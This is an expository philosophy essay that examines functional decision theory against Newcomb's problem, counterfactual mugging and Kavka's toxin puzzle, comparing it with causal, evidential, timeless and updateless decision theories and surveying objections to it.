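# Counterfactual Mugging and the Toxin Puzzle as Tests of Functional Decision Theory

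## Functional decision theory and how it treats observations

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two theories philosophers most often defend, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under FDT, a person should regard her choice as the output of a mathematical function and pick the output that would make the world as a whole best in expectation. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The three theories mostly recommend the same everyday choices. Their recommendations differ when something in the world matches a person's choice without being an effect of it, usually because someone has predicted her choice.

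Two thought experiments challenge FDT at different points. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an honest and extremely good predictor, Omega, that asks an agent for $100 because a fair coin has landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails.

The toxin puzzle comes from Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire will pay a person a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day. A brain scanner reads her intention at midnight, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks the toxin.

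In both cases, the unpleasant act comes too late to affect the reward. The coin has already landed, and whether the million is in the bank is settled by the afternoon. Whether it can still be rational to pay or to drink depends on how an agent should compare her options, which people disagreed about before either puzzle existed.

### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The usual starting point is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take two boxes ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in the box.

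According to EDT, one should choose the act that would be the best news, given what one has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares call their EDT agent Eve. She reasons that if she learnt that she one-boxes, box B would be 99% likely to be full, and her expected payoff would be 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learnt that she two-boxes, box B would be only 1% likely to be full, and her expected payoff would be 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So Eve takes one box and usually leaves rich.

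CDT is the theory that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, given what one has observed. Carl, who follows CDT, reasons that his choice cannot affect the past, so the probability *p* that box B is full is the same whichever option he picks. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so he takes both boxes. The predictor typically foresees this and leaves box B empty, so Carl gets only $1,000.

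EDT agents make more money than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, but the standard case against EDT is the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Eve enjoys smoking but abstains, because learning that she smokes would be bad news about her arteries. Carl smokes, because he sees that smoking won't affect the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, since Eve has to be ignorant of her own desires for it to work, but they take one lesson from it. Carl would gladly sign a binding contract to one-box if he were offered it before the predictor made her prediction, but he would turn down a binding contract never to smoke, because he would gain nothing from it. The two cases have the same pattern of correlations, so some other difference between a predictor and a lesion must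 matter to the decision.

### The decision function

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a predictor differs from a lesion because the predictor models the agent to work out what she will choose. They make this precise by defining an agent's decision function, the mathematical function from her beliefs, goals and observations to her acts. Her brain computes this function when she decides, and a good predictor's model of her computes the same function or something close to it.

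Two things subjunctively depend on a function when both would differ if its output differed. Yudkowsky and Soares, who call this relation subjunctive dependence, illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other will too, even though no signal passes between them. They agree because both compute the same function. They need not share a design or a history. A human calculator and an alien one at the far end of the universe would still agree about the sum. Either one might malfunction, which weakens the connection but doesn't remove it.

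Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down what the calculator displays would have written something else had the display been different. Correlation alone doesn't qualify as dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink. On this view, the predictor's guess in Newcomb's problem is like the Tokyo calculator's display, and the cancer in the lesion problem is like the colour of its casing.

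The boundary of subjunctive dependence is less clear for real predictors than for calculators. Someone who guessed people's choices from their age and hobbies might do quite well without computing anything like their decision functions, and it is hard to say whether her guesses would subjunctively depend on those functions. William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT fails to one-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. FDT also requires reasoning from impossible suppositions, because a function cannot give a different output on the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal a different number. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is their theory's main drawback compared with CDT, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do such reasoning.

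### The three formulas and the place of the observation

Each theory tells the agent to pick the act *a* that makes a certain expectation as high as possible:

- EDT maximises E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)
- CDT maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT maximises E(V | do(FDT(P,G,x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome to the agent, which the examples measure in dollars, and E(V | …) is the average value she should expect under the supposition to the right of the bar. ACT is the variable for what her body does. OBS is the variable for what she observes, and *x* is what she has actually observed. P is her probability distribution over all the variables in her picture of the world. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. CDT also needs P and G, though they are implicit in its formula.

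The *do* operator comes from work on causation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(ACT = a), the agent sets the variable ACT to *a*, follows the arrows leading out of it, recalculates every variable she reaches, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In Carl's graph for Newcomb's problem, the only path out of ACT runs to the payoff. The contents of box B aren't on that path, so they don't change when he supposes a different act.

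Fiona, who follows FDT, has an additional kind of node in her graph that stands for the output of a mathematical function. One such node, FDT(P,G,x), represents what the FDT procedure returns when its inputs are her own probabilities, her own graph and the observation *x*. She can have a variable for the output without knowing it, just as one can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" before doing the addition. One arrow runs from this node to her act, and another runs to the predictor's prediction and from there to box B. When she sets the node to "one-box", box B becomes 99% likely to be full and her expectation is $990,000. When she sets it to "two-box", her expectation is $11,000. Eve gets the same figures, but Fiona derives them from a dependence she believes exists rather than from a correlation that happens to hold. In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from her decision function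 to the cancer, so she smokes.

Besides moving CDT's point of intervention one step back, FDT differs from both EDT and CDT in how it treats observations, and this second difference matters more for counterfactual mugging. The formulas for EDT and CDT include the observation as a condition, OBS = *x*. Before comparing acts, the agent updates by discarding every possibility in which she would have observed something other than *x*, and then she averages over the rest. FDT's formula has no such condition. The observation appears only in the name of the node that the agent sets. If Fiona had observed *y* instead of *x*, she would be setting FDT(P,G,y) instead of FDT(P,G,x).

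Her decision function is like a rulebook with one line for each thing she might see. What she sees determines which line she is filling in. Her average still includes the situations in which that line is never used, weighted by the probabilities they had before she saw *x*.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, which assigns an act to every observation she might make. They don't use it because, as far as they can tell, it makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, part of an online reference work, presents FDT this way. The agent finds the policy with the best expected outcome, then does what it prescribes for her actual observation. Arbital calls the result "updateless", a word that recalls Wei Dai's 2009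 updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses using the probabilities held before any observation. The two versions of FDT give the same answer in counterfactual mugging, because the agent has a decision to make only on tails.

### Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

A variant of Newcomb's problem due to Gary Drescher shows the practical effect of leaving the condition out. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *upon seeing box B full*. The rule has to specify a full box because, according to Arbital, a predictor who tried to match whatever the agent does given what the agent actually sees would face an impossible task if the agent two-boxes on a full box and one-boxes on an empty one. The agent sees a million dollars in box B and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

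Eve and Carl both say yes. Each has conditioned on the box being full, so each compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000.

Fiona is filling in the line of her rulebook for a full box. She first considers "one-box". With probability 0.99, the predictor gets this right, box B is full, and she receives $1,000,000. With probability 0.01, the predictor errs, box B is empty, and she follows the line for an empty box instead. If *q* is the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty, she then receives *q* × $1,000 on average. Her expected payoff is therefore $990,000 + *q* × $10.

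Now suppose the line reads "two-box". With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong, box B is full, and Fiona receives $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 the predictor is right, box B is empty, and the other line yields *q* × $1,000. The total is $10,010 + *q* × $990. One-boxing therefore yields at least $990,000 and two-boxing at most $11,000, so Fiona leaves the $1,000 even when she can see that box B is full.

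It is worth seeing how much of this depends on the missing condition. Keep Fiona's node, but average only over the cases in which box B turns out full. The 99% of cases in which a two-boxer would have faced an empty box now drop out, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 against $1,000,000. The verdict flips. (Yudkowsky and Soares' own text prints a stray OBS = full in the expression for this very example. It must be a slip, since their general formula and their arithmetic both do without it.)

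Many people find Fiona's choice absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which people tend to find the same choice sensible. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Nothing can force her to pay once they arrive, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

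Once in the city, Carl would gain nothing by paying, and for Eve paying would only be bad news, because it would mean she is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee in the desert that they wouldn't pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them there. Fiona would pay, so the driver gives her a lift.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the transparent-box problem and the hitchhiker problem precisely equivalent. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every outcome of the first gives the payoffs of the second. Leaving the $1,000 beside a full box becomes a loss of $1,000, the same as the hitchhiker paying. Taking both boxes when both are full becomes a loss of nothing, the same as a free ride. Finding box B empty and taking the $1,000 becomes a loss of $1,000,000, the value assigned to death in the desert. Subtracting a constant from every outcome can't change which option is best, so if someone thinks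 the hitchhiker should pay but the person with the boxes should take both, something other than the payoffs must explain the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest the cause may be the vividness of dying of thirst, or the feeling that refusing to pay would betray a rescuer. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little weight, which counts equally against using the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay to support FDT.

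### The case for such choices

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore offer three arguments that don't rely on intuition. One is from precommitment. With advance notice of the transparent boxes, Eve and Carl would both bind themselves to one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if binding oneself to an act is rational, then so is predictably acting as though one had done it, and doing so saves the trouble and expense. In Arbital's example, before the predictor arrives at the ordinary Newcomb's problem, Carl would pay an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot him if he takes box A. Once the boxes are on the table, he would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away. Some causal decision theorists accept this kind of reversal and deny that it is irrational. They can say that binding oneself changes which acts are possible, while merely acting as if bound does not. They therefore reject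 the step from "it would be rational to bind myself" to "it is rational to act as if bound".

Economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to leave her worse off, but Eve does. Facing transparent boxes, she would expect to get about $11,000. If she could wear a blindfold, and the predictor went by what she would do blindfolded, she would be back in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and expect $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to see what is in the boxes. Fiona has no use for a blindfold, since she acts the same way with or without one.

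Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the argument from utility, which is that agents who leave the $1,000 behind do better. Agents who follow FDT nearly always find a full box, while those who follow CDT or EDT nearly always find an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments get their force from this difference.

Two-boxers can reply, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz does in his review of the FDT paper, that taking both boxes in the transparent problem guarantees the agent $1,000 more than she would otherwise get. He adds that it is no surprise if a situation set up to favour one-boxers makes them rich. The causal decision theorist James Joyce had made a similar point about the original problem, in a passage that Arbital quotes. His two-boxer, Rachel, admits to wishing she were the type who one-boxes. She envies the better options such people receive, but this doesn't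 commit her to thinking that they choose well from among them.

The two sides average over different groups of people. One-boxers come out far ahead among everyone who enters the transparent problem, but among those who see a full box, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. Preferring the first comparison means judging a choice *ex ante*, by the probabilities held before the observation, and the two sides disagree about whether one should do that. The argument from utility is therefore good evidence that an agent should want, beforehand, to be like Fiona, but weaker evidence that someone who can already see the money should act like her.

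### Which problems count as fair

A sufficiently hostile set-up can make any decision theory lose. For example, a mind reader might give a million dollars only to followers of EDT. To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand, not on how she arrives at that behaviour. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. A different problem that gives a prize to people who *would* two-box in Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the prize depends on behaviour outside that problem. They report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

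They also admit that fairness is hard to define exactly. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, though its rules depend only on behaviour, and it isn't clear how to construct an equivalent game for Carl. According to Arbital, each theory also has its own standard of fairness. By CDT's standard, a problem is fair when the results depend only on the physical act and not on anybody's prediction of it, and Carl does as well as anyone on such problems. A causal decision theorist can therefore dismiss Newcomb's problem as unfair without contradicting himself, and anyone who wants to use fairness to judge between the theories has to explain why the wider class of problems is the right one.

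Counterfactual mugging seems fair in the FDT paper's sense, since Omega cares only about what the agent would do if asked. The toxin puzzle is a harder case because the billionaire pays for an intention, so the puzzle is fair only if that intention matches what the person will do.

### What each puzzle isolates

The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes already distinguish FDT from its rivals, but they don't separate two of its features, choosing the output of one's algorithm and not updating on observations. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* shows this with timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that also has the agent choose the output of her algorithm but, in its basic form, lets her update on what she sees. This agent pays the driver too. She knows that she is in the city, but her being there depends on what her algorithm does in the city. When she supposes that it refuses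 to pay, she has to recalculate how she got there, and in the recalculated story she dies in the desert. Updating does her no harm because her supposed choice can undo the observation too.

A coin toss is different because no output of the agent's decision function would have made the coin land heads. If she updates on tails before comparing her options, she excludes the branch with the $10,000, whatever she supposes about her own algorithm, and paying just loses her $100. She can therefore accept everything about calculators and subjunctive dependence and still keep her money. She has a reason to pay only if she continues to give weight to a possibility she knows didn't happen. Nesov's set-up also rules out prior commitment and repeated play as reasons to pay, since she hears of the game only after the toss and will never meet Omega again.

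The toxin puzzle has no coin toss, but like the hitchhiker's problem it links a present state of mind to a later act. Arbital describes the hitchhiker's later choice as fixing both whether she pays in the city and what she already knows in the desert about whether she will. The driver reads that knowledge in her face. Kavka's scanner instead detects an intention, and Kavka takes care to remove other links between the intention and the act. The person in his story remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to find that earlier winners were the ones who drank. Her nephew, a private investigator, discovers that she is the first to receive the offer or, in another version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. Without evidence that winners tended to drink, she could still have a reason to drink if her intention at midnight depends on the same function that will determine what she does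 in the afternoon.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not work through either puzzle by name, so FDT's answers have to be derived from its formula and from discussions of similar cases. This is fairly mechanical for the mugging, because the story specifies the coin, the prediction and the probabilities that Fiona's graph requires. For the toxin puzzle, one first has to decide whether the graph contains an arrow from Fiona's decision function to her intention at midnight, which depends on what an intention is.

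## Counterfactual mugging: the calculation in favour of paying

In Nesov's story, Omega asks an agent for $100 because a fair coin has landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. Paying will change nothing else, and Omega can predict whether she would pay even if it never asks her.

Before the toss, the two outcomes are equally likely. If she is someone who refuses to pay, she gains and loses nothing either way, so the game is worth $0 to her. If she is someone who pays, she loses $100 on one outcome and gains $10,000 on the other, so the game is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. *Counterfactual Mugging* points out that giving up the $100 looks like a good idea before the toss but a bad one after it.

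Nesov's postscript removes one more reason for paying. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin toss that depends on a quantum event comes up heads in some worlds and tails in others, and all of these worlds are real. Someone who believed this might pay for the sake of the people very like her who saw heads. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of worlds, so practically nobody in any world collects the $10,000.

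### Why CDT and EDT refuse

Carl and Eve, the followers of CDT and EDT, both begin by updating on tails. Carl then compares two numbers:

- E(V | do(ACT = pay), OBS = tails) = −$100
- E(V | do(ACT = refuse), OBS = tails) = $0

Eve's formula has no *do* operator but gives the same numbers as Carl's. They disagreed in Newcomb's problem because Eve let the predictor's guess vary with her act and Carl did not. Here they agree, because Omega's guess affects the payoff only if the coin lands heads, and both now give heads a probability of zero.

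Carl and Eve would both have liked to bind themselves in advance. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if she refuses Omega on tails. An agent who had signed it would pay Omega the $100 to avoid losing $1,000. Omega would foresee this, so the game would be worth $4,950 to her instead of nothing. Carl and Eve would each pay almost that much for the contract. According to the LessWrong wiki, people generally agree that an agent who can bind herself beforehand should do so, and they disagree only about what an agent who didn't should do.

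Carl would commit to paying only before Omega makes its prediction, whereas Eve would commit at any time before she sees the coin. Suppose Omega makes its prediction on Monday and tosses the coin on Tuesday. Carl would sign the contract on Sunday, because his signature would cause Omega to predict that he will pay. On Monday night he would decline, because signing could no longer change the prediction and would only give him an even chance of losing $100, an average loss of $50. Eve would still sign on Monday night, because signing would be evidence that Omega had predicted she would pay, and that prediction could still matter to her. By Wednesday, both have seen the coin land tails, which makes the prediction irrelevant, so neither would sign.

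### FDT's calculation

Fiona, who follows FDT, models the problem as a graph with five nodes. COIN is heads or tails, with probability 0.5 each. FDT(P,G,tails) is what her decision function returns when she observes tails. PREDICTION is Omega's guess about that output, ACT is what her body does if Omega asks, and V is her gain in dollars. Arrows run from FDT(P,G,tails) to PREDICTION and ACT, and from COIN, PREDICTION and ACT to V. She has to find the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P,G,tails) = a)).

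1. She sets the node to "pay". COIN does not lie downstream of it, so heads and tails keep their probabilities of 0.5. PREDICTION and ACT both change to "pay". She loses $100 on tails and receives $10,000 on heads, which averages $4,950.
2. She sets the node to "refuse". PREDICTION and ACT change to "refuse". She neither loses nor gains anything on either side of the coin, which averages $0.
3. She compares $4,950 with $0, and hands over the $100.

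Fiona knows throughout that the coin landed tails. She uses that knowledge to pick the node she sets, and for nothing else.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes guesses wrong. Suppose Omega guesses correctly with probability *p*, whether Fiona would pay or refuse. If she would pay, she gets the $10,000 on heads only when Omega guesses right, so paying is worth 0.5 × *p* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $5,000*p* − $50. If she would refuse, she gets the $10,000 on heads only when Omega mistakes her for a payer, so refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − *p*). Paying is better whenever *p* is above 0.505. This threshold is close to chance because the prize is 100 times the payment. If Omega is right 99% of the time, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50.

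The coin need not be fair either. If Omega predicted perfectly and the coin had only a 1% chance of landing heads, the expected value of paying would be 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1. Fiona would then give up $100 after tails, even though heads was unlikely before the toss.

These sums hold only if Omega is accurate because its prediction depends on Fiona's decision function. In a country where nine people in ten would pay, an Omega that looks only at nationality can be right 90% of the time by predicting that everyone will pay. But that prediction doesn't depend on Fiona's function, so paying would cost her $50 on average and bring her nothing. The *p* in the formula measures how closely the prediction follows her function, which a good track record alone doesn't establish.

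If Fiona sets the same node but averages only over the cases in which she observes tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0, so she refuses, as Carl does. It therefore matters that the stray OBS = full in the FDT paper's treatment of the transparent boxes is a misprint. If it belonged to the theory, the matching expression for the mugging would contain OBS = tails, and FDT would recommend refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares can't have conditioned on a full box, because they count the $1,000 that Fiona might pick up when box B turns out empty.

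### Which probabilities go into the formula

A forum post called *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the two 0.5s come from. They can't be facts about the coin, which Nesov has made deterministic and which has already landed. They describe the agent's uncertainty before Omega spoke. FDT's formula fits this reading, because P is the agent's own probability distribution, and it makes no difference to Fiona whether the coin was truly random or only unknown to her. (Whether she should treat an unknown fact of arithmetic the same way is a harder question, to which a later section turns.)

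But before Omega spoke, the agent was uncertain about more than the coin. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a rival to Omega, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability *n* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *n*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *n* × $10,000. Refusing is better once *n* exceeds about 0.33. If the two were equally likely, refusing would be worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475.

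One commenter replies that the agent can be practically certain Omega exists, since it has now appeared, while No-mega remains a fantasy. Carl and Eve can say this, but it is odd coming from Fiona. She would have to update on Omega's appearance, and she would then need a reason not to update on the coin as well. A better reply, from another commenter, is that for every No-mega that rewards refusers, one can imagine an opposite being that rewards payers. Since there is no reason to think either more likely, the two cancel out. That leaves the chance of meeting Omega itself, which favours paying however small it is.

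Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this question by giving their agents the simplest world-model that accurately captures the problem. In the mugging, that model includes Omega and its rules but leaves the result of the toss open. This is a natural way to write the problem down, but it requires deciding, before applying the formula, which of the things Fiona knows are background and which are observations. The figure of $4,950 depends on treating the rules as background and the result of the toss as an observation.

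### Timeless and updateless decision theory

When Nesov published his puzzle in March 2009, Yudkowsky already had most of the machinery that FDT later used. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives the formula of his timeless decision theory, under which the agent picks the act A that maximises the sum, over all outcomes O, of

- Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

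The boxed arrow means "if the part on the left were so, the part on the right would follow", and she evaluates it by surgery on a graph, much as Fiona does. For the mugging, the important difference is the phrase to the right of the bar. An agent in the tails branch knows that the coin landed tails, and that fact belongs to the rest of the universe. It does not depend on her computation, so the surgery does not change it. The sum is therefore −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing.

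Yudkowsky was unhappy with this result. In July 2009 he put the mugging on a list of problems he could not solve. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, and then carry out that decision once he knew, but he had no general theory that implied he should. The LessWrong wiki calls timeless decision theory's answer undefined, which is a more accurate description of Yudkowsky's position than of the theory's formula. He did argue for paying an Omega that made such offers regularly, but in that case paying now raises the agent's chance of a prize in a later round, so even Carl would pay.

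Wei Dai's updateless decision theory followed within weeks, in a post called *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the agent as a program that receives her observation as an input. She gives each way the world might be a weight, which no input changes. For each output she might give, she works out what would happen in each world, and she returns the output with the best weighted total. In the mugging, the input is "tails". Returning "pay" loses $100 in the world where the coin landed tails. In the world where it landed heads, Omega works out what the same program does with the same input and hands over $10,000. With equal weights, the total is again $4,950. Yudkowsky conceded in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems in this way.

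FDT combines the two theories. Its graph, with nodes for the outputs of functions, comes from Yudkowsky, and its treatment of observations matches Dai's. The two camps differ somewhat in their metaphysical assumptions. In a comment under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a forum post calling for decision theorists to state their assumptions about what exists, Dai notes that he stated his own explicitly in his 2009 post. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about the status of computations and logical objects. The sum is the same whether the weights represent the chances that a world is the actual one or how much the agent cares about each of many worlds. However, someone who believes the heads world is real has a more obvious reason to care about the answer.

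### Not updating and choosing whole policies

The common description of updateless decision theory as "choosing the best policy from the original point of view" combines two separate changes to how an agent decides. She can keep considering the possibilities that her observation rules out, and she can choose a whole policy instead of a single act. Counterfactual mugging requires only the first change, since she makes only one decision.

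Choosing between policies is not enough to make an agent pay. If she updates on tails before comparing policies, "pay on tails" is worth −$100 to her and "refuse on tails" is worth $0, because she has already ruled out the branch with the prize. She therefore refuses, as she would if she compared single acts.

Dai later gave a case in which choosing policies does matter. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns her own number and must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Both win a prize if they choose differently, and otherwise neither wins anything.

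Suppose both copies follow FDT's published formula, which sets one line of the rulebook at a time. Copy 1 sets the node for what the function returns on seeing "1". To evaluate her options, she needs a probability *q* that the function returns A on seeing "2". Option A wins with probability 1 − *q* and option B with probability *q*. If she has no idea what the other copy will do, *q* is 0.5 and she is indifferent. Copy 2 is in the same position. If they both break ties by choosing the alphabetically first option, they both choose A and lose.

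Suppose the two copies now choose between four policies: always A, always B, "A on 1 and B on 2", and "B on 1 and A on 2". The last two are certain to win. Both copies run the same search and break the tie between the winning policies in the same way, so both settle on, say, "A on 1 and B on 2". Each then looks up her own number, and the copy with 1 chooses A while the copy with 2 chooses B.

Updating does not hurt the agent in Dai's case, because a copy who learns that she is number 1 doesn't rule out the other copy, who also exists and has the other number. An agent who updates but chooses policies therefore wins the prize in Dai's case and refuses to pay Omega in Nesov's. An agent who does not update but chooses single acts pays Omega and may lose the prize.

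Dai's problem involves several agents. Problems of this kind lead Yudkowsky and Soares, in their footnotes, to prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, in which the agent sets a single node representing the whole function. This change doesn't affect the result in the mugging, so a critic can't dismiss the argument for paying as a side effect of choosing policies. She has to object either to FDT's failure to update or to the graph.

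### Supposing that a function returns something else

The calculation took Fiona's graph as given, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Ideally they would have an operator that takes any sentence of logic or mathematics and adjusts an agent's probabilities to the supposition that it is true, but they don't know how to define one. Instead, they require the agent to start with a graph that records what depends on the output of her function, just as CDT requires a graph of causes. They admit that the parallel is imperfect, because Pearl has an account of how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable account for the other arrows in Fiona's graph. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

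In the mugging, the story says that Omega can work out what Fiona would do, so the arrow from her function to Omega's prediction seems unproblematic. The difficulty is in what she supposes when she follows the arrow. If her function in fact returns "pay" on tails, the $0 in her second step is the payoff in a mathematically impossible situation.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that such suppositions have any definite content. He starts from proofs by contradiction, in which a mathematician supposes, for example, that there is a largest prime and accepts whatever follows until she reaches a contradiction. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If Fiona's suppositions work the same way, then supposing that her function had returned "refuse" implies both that Omega would have given her nothing and that Omega would have given her a million dollars, so she would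 have no definite payoffs to compare.

Suppose that she blocks these inferences somehow. Schwarz also worries that her adjusted probabilities will no longer obey the standard rules of probability. While she supposes that her function returns "refuse", she presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that it doesn't. The rules forbid her from being certain of the axioms but not of what they entail. This undermines the FDT paper's claim that a theorem of Joyce's applies to FDT as readily as to CDT. The theorem derives the maximising of expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences, but it assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent under supposition.

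Schwarz also points out that "the function returns *a* on input *x*" is a claim about all times and places, and that there are no good models for supposing such general claims, even when they are possible. For example, when Fiona supposes that her function returns "refuse" to Omega, it is unclear whether she should hold fixed what it returns to the driver in the hitchhiker problem. If she doesn't, she might pay Omega because of what a different output would imply for her in the desert. The five-node graph gives a clear answer only because it omits the hitchhiker problem.

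Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before Schwarz published these objections, but they anticipated the general complaint and called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also doesn't have to reason about impossibilities in general, only to answer questions such as how this predictor's guess would change if her function returned something else. People handle such questions fairly well.

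The appeal to mathematicians is the weaker half of the reply. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* makes the same point more carefully, using two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both compute 123 × 456. By the usual rules for causal graphs, an observer who already knew the exact starting state of both machines should learn nothing about the Venus calculator by looking at the Mars one. Yet if she sees 56,088 on Mars, she will expect 56,088 on Venus. Her uncertainty about the product behaves like a common cause of the two displays, so it seems to need a node in her graph. This is a good argument for such nodes, but it works only while she doesn't know the product. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a clever Fiona will be almost certain of her own choice and must still be able to evaluate the alternative, and ignorance can't explain how she does that.

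The point about the size of the task is stronger, at least in the mugging. Hardly anyone who understands Nesov's story doubts that Omega would give a refuser nothing on heads, even if they think paying is absurd. The lack of a formal account is a serious gap in FDT as a general theory, and it would matter more here if Omega were a person with ordinary insight, or if the prediction were based on someone only roughly similar to Fiona.

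Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT is in no better position, because a deterministic Carl can perform only one of the acts he considers. But Carl's other acts conflict with the past and the laws of nature, not with arithmetic. Schwarz sees nothing impossible in the scenario Carl imagines. If we ask what would have happened had Carl taken one box, we can imagine that his decision function also returned "one-box".

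Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. Fiona could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses. Such agents exist, so this supposition is false but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, and they thought it did not avoid the problem. The predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To keep the prediction consistent with her act, she would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function behaved differently, so she would again be supposing something impossible.

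This reply seems too quick for the mugging. Omega bases its prediction on the person's mind, so if she had been a different kind of person, that would have caused Omega to predict something different. The expected payoffs are still $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, provided that she doesn't update on tails. The reply works better against using Schwarz's supposition in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms, because supposing that one twin is a different kind of person doesn't change the other. Most of FDT's advice about Omega could therefore be justified without counterpossibles, though its advice about distant copies might not be.

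The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) includes a correspondent's suggestion for avoiding the dispute. He thinks people's decision theories are fine, but they lack a correct way to formalise problems that contain very good predictors. Given one, game theorists would find the right answer with their usual methods. One can formalise the mugging so that the player first decides what she will do on tails, then the coin is tossed, and then Omega pays or collects. Paying is then worth $4,950 by textbook methods, and no impossible suppositions are necessary. But Nesov's agent has to decide after the toss, so a critic of paying will say that this formalisation describes a different game.

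### Pragmatic FDT

A more recent proposal, pragmatic FDT, is meant to keep the useful part of the theory without the impossible suppositions. It also does away with defining when two algorithms are the same. MacAskill had challenged FDT's supporters to say whether an ordinary calculator runs the same algorithm as a foreign one that shows a minus sign on positive results and omits it on negative ones. Pragmatic FDT requires only that one can translate either machine's outputs into the other's.

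The agent first works out what CDT recommends and treats it as her default. She then looks for parts of the world that match her own decision process, up to a relabelling of inputs and outputs. For each possible match, she finds the rule for choosing acts based on observations that would serve her best if the match were real, and weights the rule's value by her probability that the match is real. She follows the best of these rules if it beats the default, and otherwise follows the default.

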